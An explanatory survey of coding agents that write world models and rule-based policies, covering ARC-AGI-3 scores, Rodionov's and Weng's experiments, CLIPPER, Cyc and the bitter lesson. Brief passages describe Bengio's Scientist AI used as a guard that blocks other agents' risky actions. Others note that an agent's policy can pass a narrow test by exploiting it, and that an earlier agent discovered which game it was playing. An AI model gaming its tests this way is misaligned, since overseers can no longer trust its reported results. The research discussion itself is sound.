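*Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (Rodionov, 2026) found a smaller benefit. Rodionov's earlier agent, described in *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026), wrote a program, tested it against past observations and kept simplifying it, but it was unclear which of these steps helped. The new study compared four versions. The first had to keep a written description of the rules, and the second also had to keep a program. The third added prompts to simplify the program, and the fourth added exact replay of the recorded observations, along with templates and testing tools.

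The version with replay scored highest with both models at both effort settings, beating the written description by 2 to 13 points. But requiring a program without the other help lowered the score in three of the four comparisons. The choice of model mattered more. Averaged over the four versions, the score rose from 34% for GPT-5.4 at the lower effort setting to 73% for GPT-5.5 at the higher one.

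Both studies tested GPT-5.6 Sol at maximum effort on the same public games, which allows a rough comparison.

| System | Score |
|---|---|
| Codex, OpenAI's standard coding agent | 62.3% |
| Rodionov's agent with a written description | 96.0% |
| Schema | 96.7% |
| Rodionov's agent with a program and replay | 98.8% |

The prompts and budgets differed, so the gaps of one or two points mean little. The gap between the top two rows is much more interesting. Rodionov's agent had to state its rules, explain each failure and look for overlooked evidence when it was stuck, and these requirements seem to account for most of the improvement, even without a permanent program. The agent could still write short scripts, so this isn't a comparison between code and no code. Requiring a program and replay also used more than three times as many tokens, weighted by price.

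The two studies are easier to reconcile if the main benefit comes from testing beliefs against the record, and a program is one good way to do that. A weaker model gains more from having the test done for it. But the games were public before GPT-5.6 Sol was released, so the model may have seen them in training. Rodionov hid the games' names for this reason, after an earlier version of his set-up let an agent discover which game it was playing.

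### The scores as of November 2026

The official scores come from games that ARC Prize, the foundation behind the test, doesn't publish. In May 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*. By 20 November, ARC Prize listed 100% for GPT-6.2 Astra, 99.09% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2.

These high scores depend on how the model retains information. In the standard set-up, it can carry forward only the notes it writes, while in the adapted one, the developer's software also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. The standard scores for the November models come from two posts by Zvi Mowshowitz, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

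| Model | Standard | Adapted |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (September) | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | 97.72% |

Fable's 97.72% presumably comes from the adapted set-up, since it is far above Fable's score with the standard set-up, but ARC Prize's list doesn't label which was used. Faisal (2026) confirms in *ARC Prize 2026* that GPT-6.2 Astra needed the adapted set-up to reach 100%.

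The leading runs apparently didn't execute any programs. The standard set-up has no tools, according to OpenAI's *how two settings tripled our arc agi 3 scores*, and the adapted one changes only how it handles memory. Astra's notes contained lines such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* calls an algebraic shorthand rather than a full programming language. No interpreter ran these lines, so the model had to work out their consequences itself.

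Preserving the hidden reasoning raised Astra's score by 37 points. With its reasoning effort set to "none", Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapted set-up, against 35.2% on the standard one. So the readable notes alone can't account for the top scores. The hidden reasoning could be full of the same shorthand or in ordinary prose, and nobody outside OpenAI can check. Marcus complained that little is known about how the system works.

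In a separate test where Astra could run code, it readily wrote programs. For a maze game with guards, it wrote one to find routes, then others to handle combat and moving patrols. It also wrote one to compare its predictions with what it saw.

Programs look more important for smaller models. The ARC Prize competition requires entries to run offline on limited hardware, and Tufa Labs won the ARC-AGI-3 track with 72.56%, according to Faisal. The same team's entry had won a mid-year prize with a small open model that, according to ARC Prize, plays by writing and running Python. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) reports 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard for an open model on a single graphics card. That agent keeps files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable scripts. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, another open model, scored only 5.81% in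 ARC Prize's own listing. The models and games differ, but a gap that large suggests that files and code help a lot when a model can't manage the whole task by reasoning alone.

### Where neural models do better

ARC-AGI-3 suits programs because its rules are exact and each square has one of a few colours. Programs do much worse when quantities change smoothly. Dainese and colleagues found in 2024 that their programs predicted less accurately in environments with continuous controls. According to *VisualPatchWorld* (2026), a program written for such an environment often fits individual steps but encodes the wrong law.

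For example, suppose an agent sees a sledge moving at about 10 metres per second and slowing by 0.1 metres per second every second. One program subtracts 0.1 each second, and another subtracts 1% of the current speed. They agree exactly at 10 metres per second, but after 100 seconds the first predicts that the sledge has stopped and the second predicts that it is still moving at 3.7 metres per second. A test that checks one step at a time near the starting speed can barely distinguish them. In *VisualPatchWorld*, the language model writes the form of the law and a numerical method estimates the constants. The language model still needs several attempts to model collisions and other contact between objects.

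Neural models are well ahead of programs at predicting camera images. No one can write a readable program that predicts every pixel of a street scene, for much the same reason that no one could write rules for all of Belle and Marcus's 16-by-16 images. A neural model doesn't have to predict the whole image. MuZero, an earlier DeepMind system, learned only the quantities it needed for planning, such as the expected reward.

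Some recent systems therefore use code for only part of the job. In *Code World Model* (2026), a coding agent maintains the state of a visual world in code, and a learned video model turns that state into realistic pictures. *ProDVI* uses programs only to generate practice data for a neural network, then discards them when the real training starts. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), learned models are high-fidelity but hard to verify, while programs are verifiable and reusable, but someone has to produce one for each environment.

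### Weighing several programs at once

In the grid example, three programs fitted the record. An agent that keeps only one of them has no way to express its doubt. Bayesian updating gives each hypothesis h a probability, then revises it after seeing data d:

```
P(h | d) = P(d | h) × P(h) / (the same product added up over all the hypotheses)
```

Suppose the next level has a slippery floor, so that each permitted move fails one time in ten. The agent has taken the yellow square and made more than five moves. It then tries to enter a red square from the left, but the player does not move.

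| Hypothesis | Before | Chance of staying put | Product | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yellow square opens red ones | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.16 |
| Red blocks only from the left | 0.3 | 1 | 0.30 | 0.81 |
| Red opens after five moves | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.01 | 0.03 |

The agent now favours the second hypothesis but hasn't ruled out the others. If it tries again and gets through, the second hypothesis's probability drops to zero and the first's rises to 0.86. An agent that rejected programs after a single wrong prediction, as Schema's replay test does, would have thrown out the first hypothesis too early. Exact replay works on ARC-AGI-3 because its games are deterministic.

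A common way to set the starting probabilities is to favour short programs, for instance by halving the probability for every extra bit of length. Rodionov's prompts to simplify the program were a rough version of this, and they helped in three of four comparisons. The larger problem is that nobody can list all the hypotheses, since twenty yes-or-no choices already give about a million programs. A language model can suggest a few plausible ones, but their probabilities will add up to 1 even if the right program isn't among them.

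A probabilistic program is code that makes random choices, together with software that works backwards from an observed result to the choices that probably produced it. The random choices let it represent the slippery floor directly, which WorldCoder couldn't do because it was designed for worlds where the same action in the same state always has the same result.

*PoE-World*, which Piriyakulkij, Liang and colleagues published in 2025, had a language model write many small programs, each about one aspect of a game. The system multiplies their predictions together, raising each to a power that it learns from data. Suppose one program gives a 0.9 chance that a character in mid-air falls, and another gives a 0.9 chance that a character on a ladder stays up. If the ladder program has a weight of 2 and the other a weight of 1, then for a character on a ladder in mid-air,

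```
falls:     0.9 × 0.1² = 0.009
stays up:  0.1 × 0.9² = 0.081
```

so the combined chance of staying up is 0.9. A new rule can join the others without anyone rewriting the whole program. The team tested this on the Atari games Pong and *Montezuma's Revenge*, learning from short demonstrations, and the models carried over to levels they hadn't seen. The system received a list of objects and their positions, though, so it didn't have to find them in the picture.

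*CASSANDRA* (2026) objects that *PoE-World* can only choose among a fixed set of outcomes and that nobody has tested it in complex random environments. *CASSANDRA* asks a language model which quantities cause which others, then learns the probabilities. Aidan Curtis and colleagues, cited in *Code World Model*, used a language model to help write probabilistic programs for environments that the agent can only partly see. These methods are promising, but none has had a test as public or demanding as ARC-AGI-3.

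### Bengio's Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, wants to weigh explicit theories on a much larger scale. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), he and his colleagues proposed Scientist AI, a system that explains and predicts but pursues no goals of its own. One part generates theories that could explain the available data. The other answers questions by combining the theories' predictions, giving more weight to more probable theories.

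One use would be as a guard on other AI systems. Suppose an agent proposes an action, and a theory with probability 0.95 predicts that it is harmless while a theory with probability 0.05 predicts disaster. The average risk is 5%, so a guard with a limit of 1% would block the action. In 2024, Bengio and several of the same colleagues derived conditions under which a guard can instead rely on the most pessimistic theory that is still plausible. This is safer if the probabilities are slightly off, but it will also block many harmless actions.

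Bengio founded the non-profit LawZero in June 2025 to develop the idea, with about $30 million from donors. The results on games are relevant to only half of the plan. They show that language models can write accurate theories of small worlds and revise them when a prediction fails. Schema and Rodionov's agent each maintain one current program, so they provide little evidence about whether a system can assign sensible probabilities to many rival theories. Bengio's plan relies on a neural network to approximate those probabilities, because calculating them exactly is infeasible, and a kernel can't check whether the approximation is good. A useful milestone would be a system whose forecasts about unfamiliar, partly random games are well calibrated, so that events it gives a probability of 0.9 happen about nine times in ten. Even that wouldn't show how well the system does on questions about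 human society, where the list of theories is much more likely to omit the right one.

### The frame problem

In its early decades, symbolic AI ran into several obstacles with this kind of model. McCarthy and Patrick Hayes described one of them, the frame problem, in 1969. A logical description of an action has to include both what the action changes and everything it leaves unchanged. For a 64-by-64 grid with seven actions, a separate statement for each square and action would mean nearly 29,000 statements.

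Ordinary code removes this part of the problem because a program copies the old state and changes a few entries, leaving everything else the same by default. Logicians also found compact ways to state such a default.

The default can still be wrong. In one ARC-AGI-3 game, an agent without Schema's move-by-move check assumed that refuelling stations could be reused, but each worked only once. The agent continued for 42 actions after its first wrong prediction, returned to an empty station and ran out of energy. Comparing the whole predicted screen with the real one catches such mistakes quickly if the change is visible.

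### The qualification problem

McCarthy also pointed out that nobody can list every condition an action depends on, which is called the qualification problem. A boat will carry people across a river unless it leaks, it has no oars, or any of countless other things has gone wrong. MYCIN's advice on cholera was a serious case of this problem.

Code world models add a condition only after an action fails, as the agent did with the black square. In the ten hardest ARC-AGI-3 games, the version of Schema that didn't check each move took 58% of its actions after a prediction in the same plan had failed, so noticing the failure promptly helps a lot. On DiG-bench, a set of text games with hidden rules and few lives, GPT-6 Astra at medium effort lost 34 lives with Schema and 96 without it.

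This is real progress in settings where failures do little harm. Losing 34 lives in a text game matters little, but a driverless shuttle can't learn about wet roads through repeated failures.

### Symbol grounding

ARC-AGI-3 tests a modest form of grounding. The agent receives colour codes and has to decide which squares make up an object, which object it controls, and what to call it. Checking predictions can then test these choices. Calling a variable `key`, for example, is justified to the extent that the object it represents opens doors. Rodionov cites ARC Prize's study of 160 runs from the spring, in which some agents wrongly applied a concept from a familiar game to the new one.

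But a grid of colour codes is already a set of symbols, so these results don't show that an agent could do the same with camera images. Neural networks now do much of the work of turning images into symbols, as Harnad suggested. The remaining difficulty for a code world model is turning a network's uncertain output, such as "probably a bicycle, partly behind a van", into variables that an exact program can use.

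*Towards a Neurosymbolic Reasoning System Grounded in Schematic Representations* (Olivier and Bouraoui, 2025) builds on the theory that people understand abstract ideas through physical ones. For example, GPT-4 places vehicles of different ages along a line, so that "older" becomes a position, and a solver works out the order. The system answered 91% of a set of deduction problems correctly. Geometry gives the words some structure, but the coordinates are symbols too, and the system still relies on GPT-4 to represent ages as positions on a line. The prompts were also specific to each type of problem.

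### Common sense

In *Cognitive Models and AI Algorithms Provide Templates for Designing Language Agents*, Liu, Arumugam and colleagues (2026) describe a modern version of the "language of thought" hypothesis, in which much of human thinking resembles writing and running code. They consider programs more flexible than logical formulas for representing knowledge. If so, common sense could in principle be a very large collection of programs.

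The experiments so far haven't produced anything like that collection. When an agent guesses that a yellow square might be a key, the idea comes from the language model, which has read about thousands of games. The program records only that yellow squares open red ones in this game. ARC-AGI-3 is designed to require very little everyday knowledge, and ARC Prize warns that the benchmark's fixed rules and goals don't represent the complexity of the real world. A perfect score is therefore weak evidence that a system has common sense.

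Schema's ice maze shows how much the program still depends on the language model. The language model first had to study the new room and add its layout to the code. The program then carried out the 38-action route without calling the language model, because every prediction was right. To test whether the program works on its own, researchers could disconnect the language model after 20,000 actions and put the program in rooms it has never seen.

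## Writing rules and policies as code instead of training networks

A code world model predicts what an action will do, but a system also needs a policy, which chooses the action. In most AI systems that play games or control machines, the policy is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. A coding agent can instead write the policy as ordinary code.

People wrote rules like these by hand for decades, and XCON showed how hard they are to maintain. The argument for trying again is that the approach failed for lack of labour, which AI systems can now supply.

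### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019) makes the best-known case against building human knowledge into AI systems. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, concluded from 70 years of AI research that general methods that exploit more computing power are eventually the most effective, by a wide margin. He attributes this to the exponentially falling cost of computing. Researchers who treat computing power as fixed can improve their systems only by adding what they know about the problem, and a few years later a simpler method with far more computing power outperforms those systems.

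Chess researchers spent years trying to capture how good players think, but the program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997 relied on massive search. Much the same happened in Go about twenty years later. In speech recognition, statistical models beat systems that used knowledge of words, phonemes and the human vocal tract. In each case, building in human knowledge helped at first, but progress then levelled off.

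The chess example shows that the lesson is about knowledge people put in by hand, not about symbols as such. That knowledge lost, but a chess program that searches through explicit positions by exact rules is still a symbolic system.

Sutton also argued that the contents of minds are endlessly complex, so researchers should build in methods for discovering things rather than what they have already discovered. This objection doesn't depend on the price of computing, and cheap labour would not answer it.

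### Would unlimited labour change the result?

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel put the labour argument to Sutton in a 2025 interview, *Richard Sutton* (Patel). Patel took the bitter lesson to mean that hand-tuning by researchers works but grows much more slowly than computing power, and Sutton agreed. Patel then supposed that someone had built artificial general intelligence (AGI), giving the world an "avalanche of millions of AI researchers" whose number would grow as fast as computing power. He asked whether it might then make sense for them to do "good old-fashioned AI", the usual name for hand-built symbolic systems.

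Patel asked this as a question and made it conditional on AGI. Sutton first replied that anyone who already has AGI is "done". When Patel pointed out that AlphaZero had improved on AlphaGo, which was already superhuman, Sutton answered that AlphaZero did so by dropping human knowledge and learning only from experience. But he also called the bitter lesson "an empirical observation about a particular period in history", and said it need not hold for the next 70 years.

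The scarcity mattered because computing power can grow much faster than a team of people. If the price of computing halves every two years, the same budget buys about a million times as much after 40 years, but it doesn't buy a larger team. If AI systems do the team's work, the amount of work done can grow with computing power. Researchers can test a weaker version of this argument without AGI, because coding agents already write and repair rules cheaply.

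### What Cyc's labour bought

Doug Lenat started Cyc in 1984 to give computers the knowledge that writers assume every reader has. For example, people have to be awake to eat, and half a lump of peanut butter is still a lump of peanut butter, while half a table is not a table (Lenat, 1995).

To find such facts, Cyc's staff read ordinary text and looked for places where the reader needs them. *Getting from Generative AI to Trustworthy AI* (Lenat and Marcus, 2023) gives the example of a horse being led into a barn while "its head" is wet. Here "its" refers to the horse, but in "its roof" it would refer to the barn. The staff therefore recorded that horses have heads and barns have roofs. They then generalized such facts as far as they could while keeping them usually true, for example to animals having heads, and added related facts, such as that two horses don't share a head.

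A good general rule could save a lot of work. Cyc would have needed on the order of a hundred million separate rules to cover facts such as "no moose is a mouse" for the 10,000 most common kinds of living thing. The staff instead loaded the biological classification and added a single rule that two groups have no members in common unless one contains the other.

According to *CYC*, a person-century of work had produced about a million axioms by the mid-1990s, or 10,000 per person-year. Liu's *Cyc*, an obituary for the project, puts the eventual total at 30 million rules, 2,000 person-years and $200 million, or 15,000 rules per person-year at just under $7 per rule. The two counts may not cover quite the same things, but they suggest that the staff became only about 50% more productive over decades in which computing became thousands of times cheaper.

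Lenat and Marcus report that when the company behind Cyc tried larger teams, total output generally fell because the work became less coherent and reporting chains grew longer. AI agents may have similar trouble, since some agents working on large software projects have broken each other's proofs.

Making Cyc reason quickly also took human work. Its general theorem prover was so slow that more than a million queries in a row timed out when they reached it, and around 2013 the staff quietly turned it off. Cyc relied instead on more than 1,100 specialised reasoners, for tasks such as balancing chemical equations or following a chain of locations from a city up to its galaxy. When Cyc was too slow at a new task, the staff asked human experts how they avoided the cumbersome steps, and often wrote another reasoner based on the answer.

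In 2016, MIT Technology Review's *An AI with 30 Years Worth of Knowledge Finally Goes to Work* reported that Cyc's developers considered it ready for use after 31 years. Lenat and Marcus say Cyc can often produce hundred-step arguments in seconds. Liu finds no evidence that it ever achieved general intelligence, and says the company's secrecy made matters worse.

Cyc's failure is consistent with the labour argument, but it is weak evidence that more labour would have worked. Cyc's thirty million rules did not produce a general reasoner. Someone who accepts the labour argument could say that it needed thirty billion, and Sutton could reply that no number would be enough. AI labour may make it affordable to try thirty billion. If an agent could write and check a rule for one cent, thirty million rules would cost $300,000 and thirty billion would cost $300 million, which is 1.5 times what Cyc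 cost.

### Game and control policies with no neural network

Jiayi Weng maintains software that runs game environments for AI research, and wanted to test it without running a neural network each time. *Learning Beyond Gradients* (Weng, 2026) describes how Weng asked OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.4, to write a policy for the Atari game Breakout. The first result was mediocre. Weng then asked Codex to maintain a whole process of finding out what the controls do, writing code to locate the ball and paddle, playing full games, recording the results, watching videos of the failures, editing the policy, and checking that older abilities still work.

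In Breakout, the player moves a paddle to bounce a ball into rows of bricks. The first version scored 99, and later ones improved in four main stages.

| Score | How the policy worked | What still went wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 387 | It moved the paddle to where the ball would land, allowing for bounces off the walls | The ball settled into a repeating path that hit no new bricks |
| 507 | After a long spell without points, it aimed up to 12 pixels to one side to break the loop | The paddle ran too far ahead of fast, low balls |
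| 839 | It aimed only three steps ahead of those balls | Late in the game, the sideways aim pulled the paddle away from the ball |
| 864 | After clearing the first wall, it reduced the sideways aim as the ball came near, and corrected for a delay in the paddle | Nothing, since 864 is the maximum |

The last change is easy to follow in the code. Once the ball is within eight steps of the paddle, the policy reduces the offset in proportion to the steps remaining, so a 12-pixel offset becomes 6 pixels at four steps and zero on contact. Codex also tried many other changes at this stage that made no difference.

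These versions read the ball's position from the game's memory. Codex then replaced the memory-reading code with code that finds the paddle, ball and bricks by colour on the screen. This version also reached 864, after 14,504 steps of play. Weng warns against describing this as learning the game from images in 14,504 steps, because Codex had already worked out the strategy.

Codex also wrote controllers for simulated robots. One of them, Ant, has four legs and eight joints and scores points mainly by moving forward. Codex began with a rhythmic gait that moved the left and right legs in opposite phase and averaged 2,291 points. Steering corrections and a more complex rhythm raised this to 3,162. Adding planning improved the score most. At every step, the controller used a copy of the physics simulator to test dozens of small corrections to the gait a few steps ahead, then made the first move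 of the best one. The final version averaged about 6,006 over five runs. A similar design for HalfCheetah, a two-legged runner, averaged 11,837.

Weng describes both results as in the range of common deep reinforcement learning results. However, the planner could test actions in an exact copy of the simulated world, which a trained network usually doesn't have when it chooses an action. A real robot would need a world model instead, and it is difficult to make one accurate. Without planning, the hand-written gait scored only about half as much.

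VizDoom is a first-person shooting game, so its screen is harder for code to read. Codex's policy finds enemies and supplies by looking for connected patches of certain colours. It fights when it detects a monster, looks for supplies when health or ammunition is low, and otherwise explores. It averaged 557 points over ten runs, with a lowest score of 440. Earlier versions used the game's map and special rules for particular starting positions, but Weng's final version uses neither.

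### What happened across 342 Atari runs

Breakout and Ant could be lucky choices, so Weng gave Codex the same instructions for all 57 games in a standard Atari collection. Codex tried each game three times using the screen and three times using the game's memory, for a total of 342 runs. Nobody gave it hints during the runs. The instructions forbade training a neural network or reading the games' source code.

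The usual measure scales each game's score so that 1 is the human baseline. PPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, provides the comparison.

| Steps of play | Code using the screen | Code using memory | PPO, two versions |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1 million | 0.32 | 0.26 | Clearly lower |
| About 10 million | 0.81 | 0.59 | 0.88 and 0.92 |

These are medians across the games. The code policies were ahead early on, but PPO had passed them by the ten-million-step mark. The comparison counts only steps of play, not the computing Codex used to read logs and write programs. PPO is also a fairly modest baseline, because later neural systems such as MuZero score far higher on these games, though with much more play.

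A network trained with PPO starts without any concept of a ball, whereas GPT-5.4 was trained on text about many of these games and about bouncing, aiming and dodging in general. This probably explains a large part of why it needed less play. If so, the experiment is better evidence that a language model can turn prior knowledge into code than that it can learn from scratch by writing code.

*Montezuma's Revenge* had the worst result of the games that Weng discusses in detail. The player has to climb, jump and collect keys in a long, exact order before earning any points. One run scored 400 points with a policy that essentially played back a fixed sequence of 86 macro-actions, each a short series of moves, without reacting to the screen. This could work because Weng had turned off the random repetition of moves that researchers often add to stop players from memorising a route. Weng concludes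 that such games need stronger kinds of program, with memory, search and ways to recover when a plan goes wrong.

Weng also cannot imagine an agent writing pure Python, with no neural network, that does well at labelling the photographs in ImageNet, a huge image dataset. The proposed robot design is therefore a neurosymbolic system that uses small neural networks to recognise objects, rules for control and safety, and a language model to revise the rules.

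### Agents compared with plain search

A search program can write better symbolic policies than a coding agent. *Synthesizing Reactive Character Behaviors for Continuous Games via Programmatic Policy Search* (2026) compared Codex, running GPT-5.5, with a program that builds short expressions in a small special-purpose language and tests huge numbers of them. The search program did substantially better, though it ran on one laptop and used no language model. Codex tested only about 540 policies on average and often settled too early on a narrow strategy. In a third method, the agent wrote an outline with gaps, and the search filled them.

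This is roughly what we would expect from the bitter lesson, since search is one of the two general methods Sutton favours. It also shows that someone can accept the lesson and still end up with readable code.

When agents choose their own methods, they seem to favor older ones, mainly if-then rules and hand-weighted scores for each possible action. *Can AI Agents Learn Their Way to the Top* (2026) examined 84 winning policies that agents had written for a long-running competition across 12 games. Most of the code consisted of these rules and scores, and much less of it looked ahead through possible moves.

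### CLIPPER: learning rules from examples

Game policies are hard to compare with older rule-based methods because each game needs a different kind of program. Prediction from tables of data is a cleaner test because researchers were writing software for it long before language models. In *Coding LLMs Can Be Harnessed to Learn Interpretable Models from Data*, Kumar, Cohen and Cohen (2026) took one of the older rule-based methods, SLIPPER, and replaced only the part that writes the rules. They called the new version CLIPPER.

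Both methods use boosting, which builds a set of rules one at a time and concentrates each new rule on cases that the earlier ones get wrong. Suppose the task is to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. Every person in the training data starts with the same weight, and the weights add up to 1. CLIPPER shows a language model up to 100 people, chosen with probabilities that depend on the weights, and the model writes a rule as a short Python function. The software then applies the rule to all the training data. Let p be the total weight of the high earners it covers and q the total weight of the others it covers. The rule gets the weight

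```
α = ½ log( (p + ε) / (q + ε) ),   where ε = 1/(2n)
```

and n is the number of training examples. The tiny ε prevents division by zero.

If a rule about education and working hours has p = 0.3 and q = 0.1, then α is about 0.55. The software multiplies the weight of each high earner the rule covers by e^(−0.55), or 0.58, and the weight of everyone else it covers by e^(0.55), or 1.73. Both groups now have a total weight of about 0.17, so the rule does no better than chance on the reweighted data, and the software has to find a different rule next.

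The program makes a prediction by adding the weights of the rules that apply to a person to a starting value that usually favours "no". If the starting value is −0.8 and two rules with weights 0.55 and 0.40 apply, the total is 0.15, so the prediction is "yes". This step doesn't use a language model, and anyone can see which rules led to the answer.

With 1,200 training examples, CLIPPER made errors on 22.5% of new cases, averaged over seven datasets, compared with 23.4% for SLIPPER. Both methods could use only 100 examples to write each rule. SLIPPER normally has no such limit, and its error fell to 22.0% when it searched all 1,200 examples. When the researchers added a summary of the full data to CLIPPER's prompt, CLIPPER improved and beat the unrestricted SLIPPER at eight of nine training sizes, losing only at 2,000 examples. So the language model helps most when there are few examples,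 and conventional search catches up as the data grows.

CLIPPER's advantage was much larger on text. Across five collections of messages and reviews, with 750 training examples, its error was 14.8% and SLIPPER's was 26.0%. SLIPPER's only input is which words are present, which could explain part of the gap, but CLIPPER's error was still only 16.4% when its rules could test only for words. The language model has already learned which words express praise or disappointment, so the training data doesn't have to contain every one.

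To test whether background knowledge explained the gains on tables, Kumar and colleagues replaced names, such as those of columns and categories, with meaningless labels and left the rest of the data unchanged. With 250 training examples, the average error over eight datasets rose from 22.7% to 23.8%. This increase is about as large as CLIPPER's lead over the restricted SLIPPER at 1,200 examples. The two figures come from different training sizes and slightly different datasets, but they are consistent with most of the lead coming from the model's world knowledge.

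The procedure for writing rules mattered more than the choice of model. Six language models had error rates within 1.5 percentage points of one another when used in CLIPPER. With 1,200 examples, asking for all the rules at once gave an error of 24.8%, compared with 22.4% when the rules were built up gradually. General coding agents running the strongest models did about as well as CLIPPER running a cheap model at around $0.04 per run. These agents often wrote conventional search programs instead of composing rules themselves, and some tried to download existing rule-learning software.

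CLIPPER is good evidence that language models can write short, readable and accurate sets of rules. The typical set had about 5 to 14 rules. But Kumar and colleagues compared CLIPPER mainly with other readable methods, so the study doesn't show how much accuracy people give up by choosing rules over a neural network.

### Perception resists rules

People who debated Patel's question on internet forums raised several objections that the experiments only partly answer. A former robotics developer challenged anyone to write a function that counts the palm trees in a photograph. The input is millions of numbers, and no single number has anything to do with palm trees. The developer argued that any function that worked would itself be an enormous array of numbers with some added complications, so writing it by hand would not make it any clearer.

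The VizDoom policy shows that code can read some screens. *Think Offline, Act in Real Time* (2026) describes other policies that do so in real time, with an action allowed every 200 milliseconds and no calls to the language model during play. But these results do little to answer the objection, because a computer draws a game's screen from a limited set of shapes and colours, and a photograph has no such regularity.

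A common reply is to use networks for perception and code for everything else. *Agent Behavior as Code* (Qi, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) tests a similar approach in office and customer-service tasks. The agent writes a program for a type of task, and the program can call a neural network for steps that need one. When a similar task comes up, the software first tries to reuse the program with new values. Qi and colleagues compared this approach with an ordinary agent using the same model.

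| Task | Program with neural calls | Ordinary agent |
|---|---|---|
| School maths problems with varying numbers | 98.3% | 97.3% |
| Telecom customer service, right four times out of four | 71.9% | 47.4% |
| Basic tasks on a business website | 62.4% | 84.9% |

The maths problems also cost about a seventh as much to solve, because an existing program solved 92.6% of them with new values. The website test had only 31 tasks, so some of that gap may be chance. Even so, the pattern makes sense, because code works well when the same task recurs with different details and helps less when each page needs fresh interpretation.

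Another reply is that rules do best where data is scarce. A neural network could learn to predict the planets' positions from 10,000 recorded ones, but Newton's laws can predict them from a few measurements and also work for planets nobody has recorded. This advantage depends on somebody knowing the law, though CLIPPER's results with few examples support a weaker version of the claim.

### The labour could go to networks instead

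AI labour makes both hand-written rules and research on neural networks cheaper. Critics on the forums argued that enough AI researchers to reach general intelligence through rules would also be enough to take neural networks much further. One of them estimated that a machine learning researcher paid $1 million a year costs about as much as 30 high-end AI chips. If AI researchers cost far less than that, it becomes worth having them make many special-purpose improvements that save computing, and most of these would be improvements to networks.

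The labour argument shows that AI can make writing rules practical, but not that rules will be the most capable method. Rules would be more capable only if an hour of AI labour achieved more when spent on them than on networks. Weng's experiments don't test this, because nobody gave a second set of agents the same budget to design and train networks. *Heuristic Learning for Active Flow Control Using Coding Agents* (2026), which had agents write controllers for fluid flow, notes that the agents could have written neural networks too, but the researchers deliberately restricted them to explicit rules.

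Researchers could easily run that comparison by giving two groups of agents the same tasks and total budget, and forbidding only one group from using networks. If the other group mostly chose networks and scored higher, the labour argument would fail for those tasks.

Rules can still be the better choice for someone who cares about more than the score, because they run quickly on cheap hardware and a court or regulator can examine the reason for a decision. AI labour may matter a great deal in those cases, because it takes over the work that made people give up on rules they would otherwise have preferred.

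### Does knowledge divide into simple parts?

Some mathematics supports Sutton's claim that the contents of minds are endlessly complex. Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, proved that a program able to predict every sequence up to a certain complexity must itself be about that complex. If the world is complicated enough, there may be no general reasoner that people can read from beginning to end.

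But nobody needs to read all of it at once. Some people in the debate changed their minds on this point, arguing that most tasks involve only a small part of what a system knows, and that this part may be simple. Examples include CLIPPER's small rule sets and Cyc's rule about biological groups, a single line that covers what would otherwise take about a hundred million.

Sceptics reply that the parts may not be separable. If each mechanism affects the system's behaviour in many unrelated situations, editing it for one situation will cause trouble in the others. This is probably true of interpreting photographs but not of applying tax tables, so the answer may differ between fields. Cyc is still the largest attempt to find out whether general knowledge can be divided into separate parts, and its results are not very encouraging.

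### Keeping the rules working

Weng thinks many old rule systems were good enough but failed because they were hard to maintain. Someone adds a rule to fix one case, another case breaks, and eventually nobody dares to delete anything. Weng calls this difficulty "coupling complexity", meaning the number of rules, tests and past decisions that a person or agent has to consider when making one change.

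XCON's 6,200 rules form about 19 million pairs, any of which might interact. If its engineers could have divided the rules into 62 modules of 100 rules each, with no interactions between modules, they would have had to consider only about 307,000 pairs. How the code is organised can therefore matter much more than its length. Weng similarly argues that a tidy 500-line policy is easier to maintain than an 80-line one in which every line affects all the others.

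Neural networks can lose old skills when they learn new ones. An agent that writes its policy as code can guard against this by turning each old skill into a test, such as a recorded game that the policy must still win. It also has to simplify the code from time to time, replacing accumulated patches with simpler code. In the Atari runs, Codex had to do this after every new best score and check that the score didn't fall. These methods can still fail, because a policy can pass a narrow test by exploiting it, and the agent can keep following a mistaken note.

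Maintaining the rules was much easier in Weng's experiments than in XCON, because the rules of Breakout never change, while DEC kept changing its products. Codex also wrote a separate program for each game, so no single program needed thousands of rules. The experiments show that agents can build rule systems cheaply, but they provide little evidence about the cost of maintaining a large one for years.

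A better test would use rules that change in the real world, such as rules for benefits or product configurations. An agent would maintain the system for a year while researchers recorded the cost of each correct change and how often changes broke something else. If the cost per change stayed about the same as the system grew tenfold, Weng would be right that agents have solved the problem that defeated XCON. If the cost rose steadily, agents would only have postponed the problem.

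### Rules that only a neural network can maintain

If agents built a system of ten million rules that worked well but that no person could maintain, it would still meet the basic definition of a symbolic reasoner, and it could run without the agent that wrote it. The Breakout policy, for example, does not need Codex running to score 864. The policies in *Coding Agents Are Zero-Shot Coordinators* (2026), which play cooperative games with unfamiliar partners, also run without further calls to a language model.

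Following one decision is easier than understanding the whole system. A person can trace which of CLIPPER's ten rules applied to a case, change one, and work out what else will change. Ant's controller is also explicit code, but it chooses each movement by comparing dozens of simulated futures, so an engineer can learn very little about what the robot will do next by reading it. With ten million interacting rules, a person might be able to trace any single answer and still have no idea what changing one rule would do. Large human-written programs already have this problem to some extent, though someone usually understands each part.

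Explicit code has advantages even when nobody understands all of it. People can freeze a version, compare it with the previous one line by line, rerun an old case exactly, and sometimes prove that the program never does a particular thing. They can do some of this with a network too, but proving anything useful about billions of weights is much harder.

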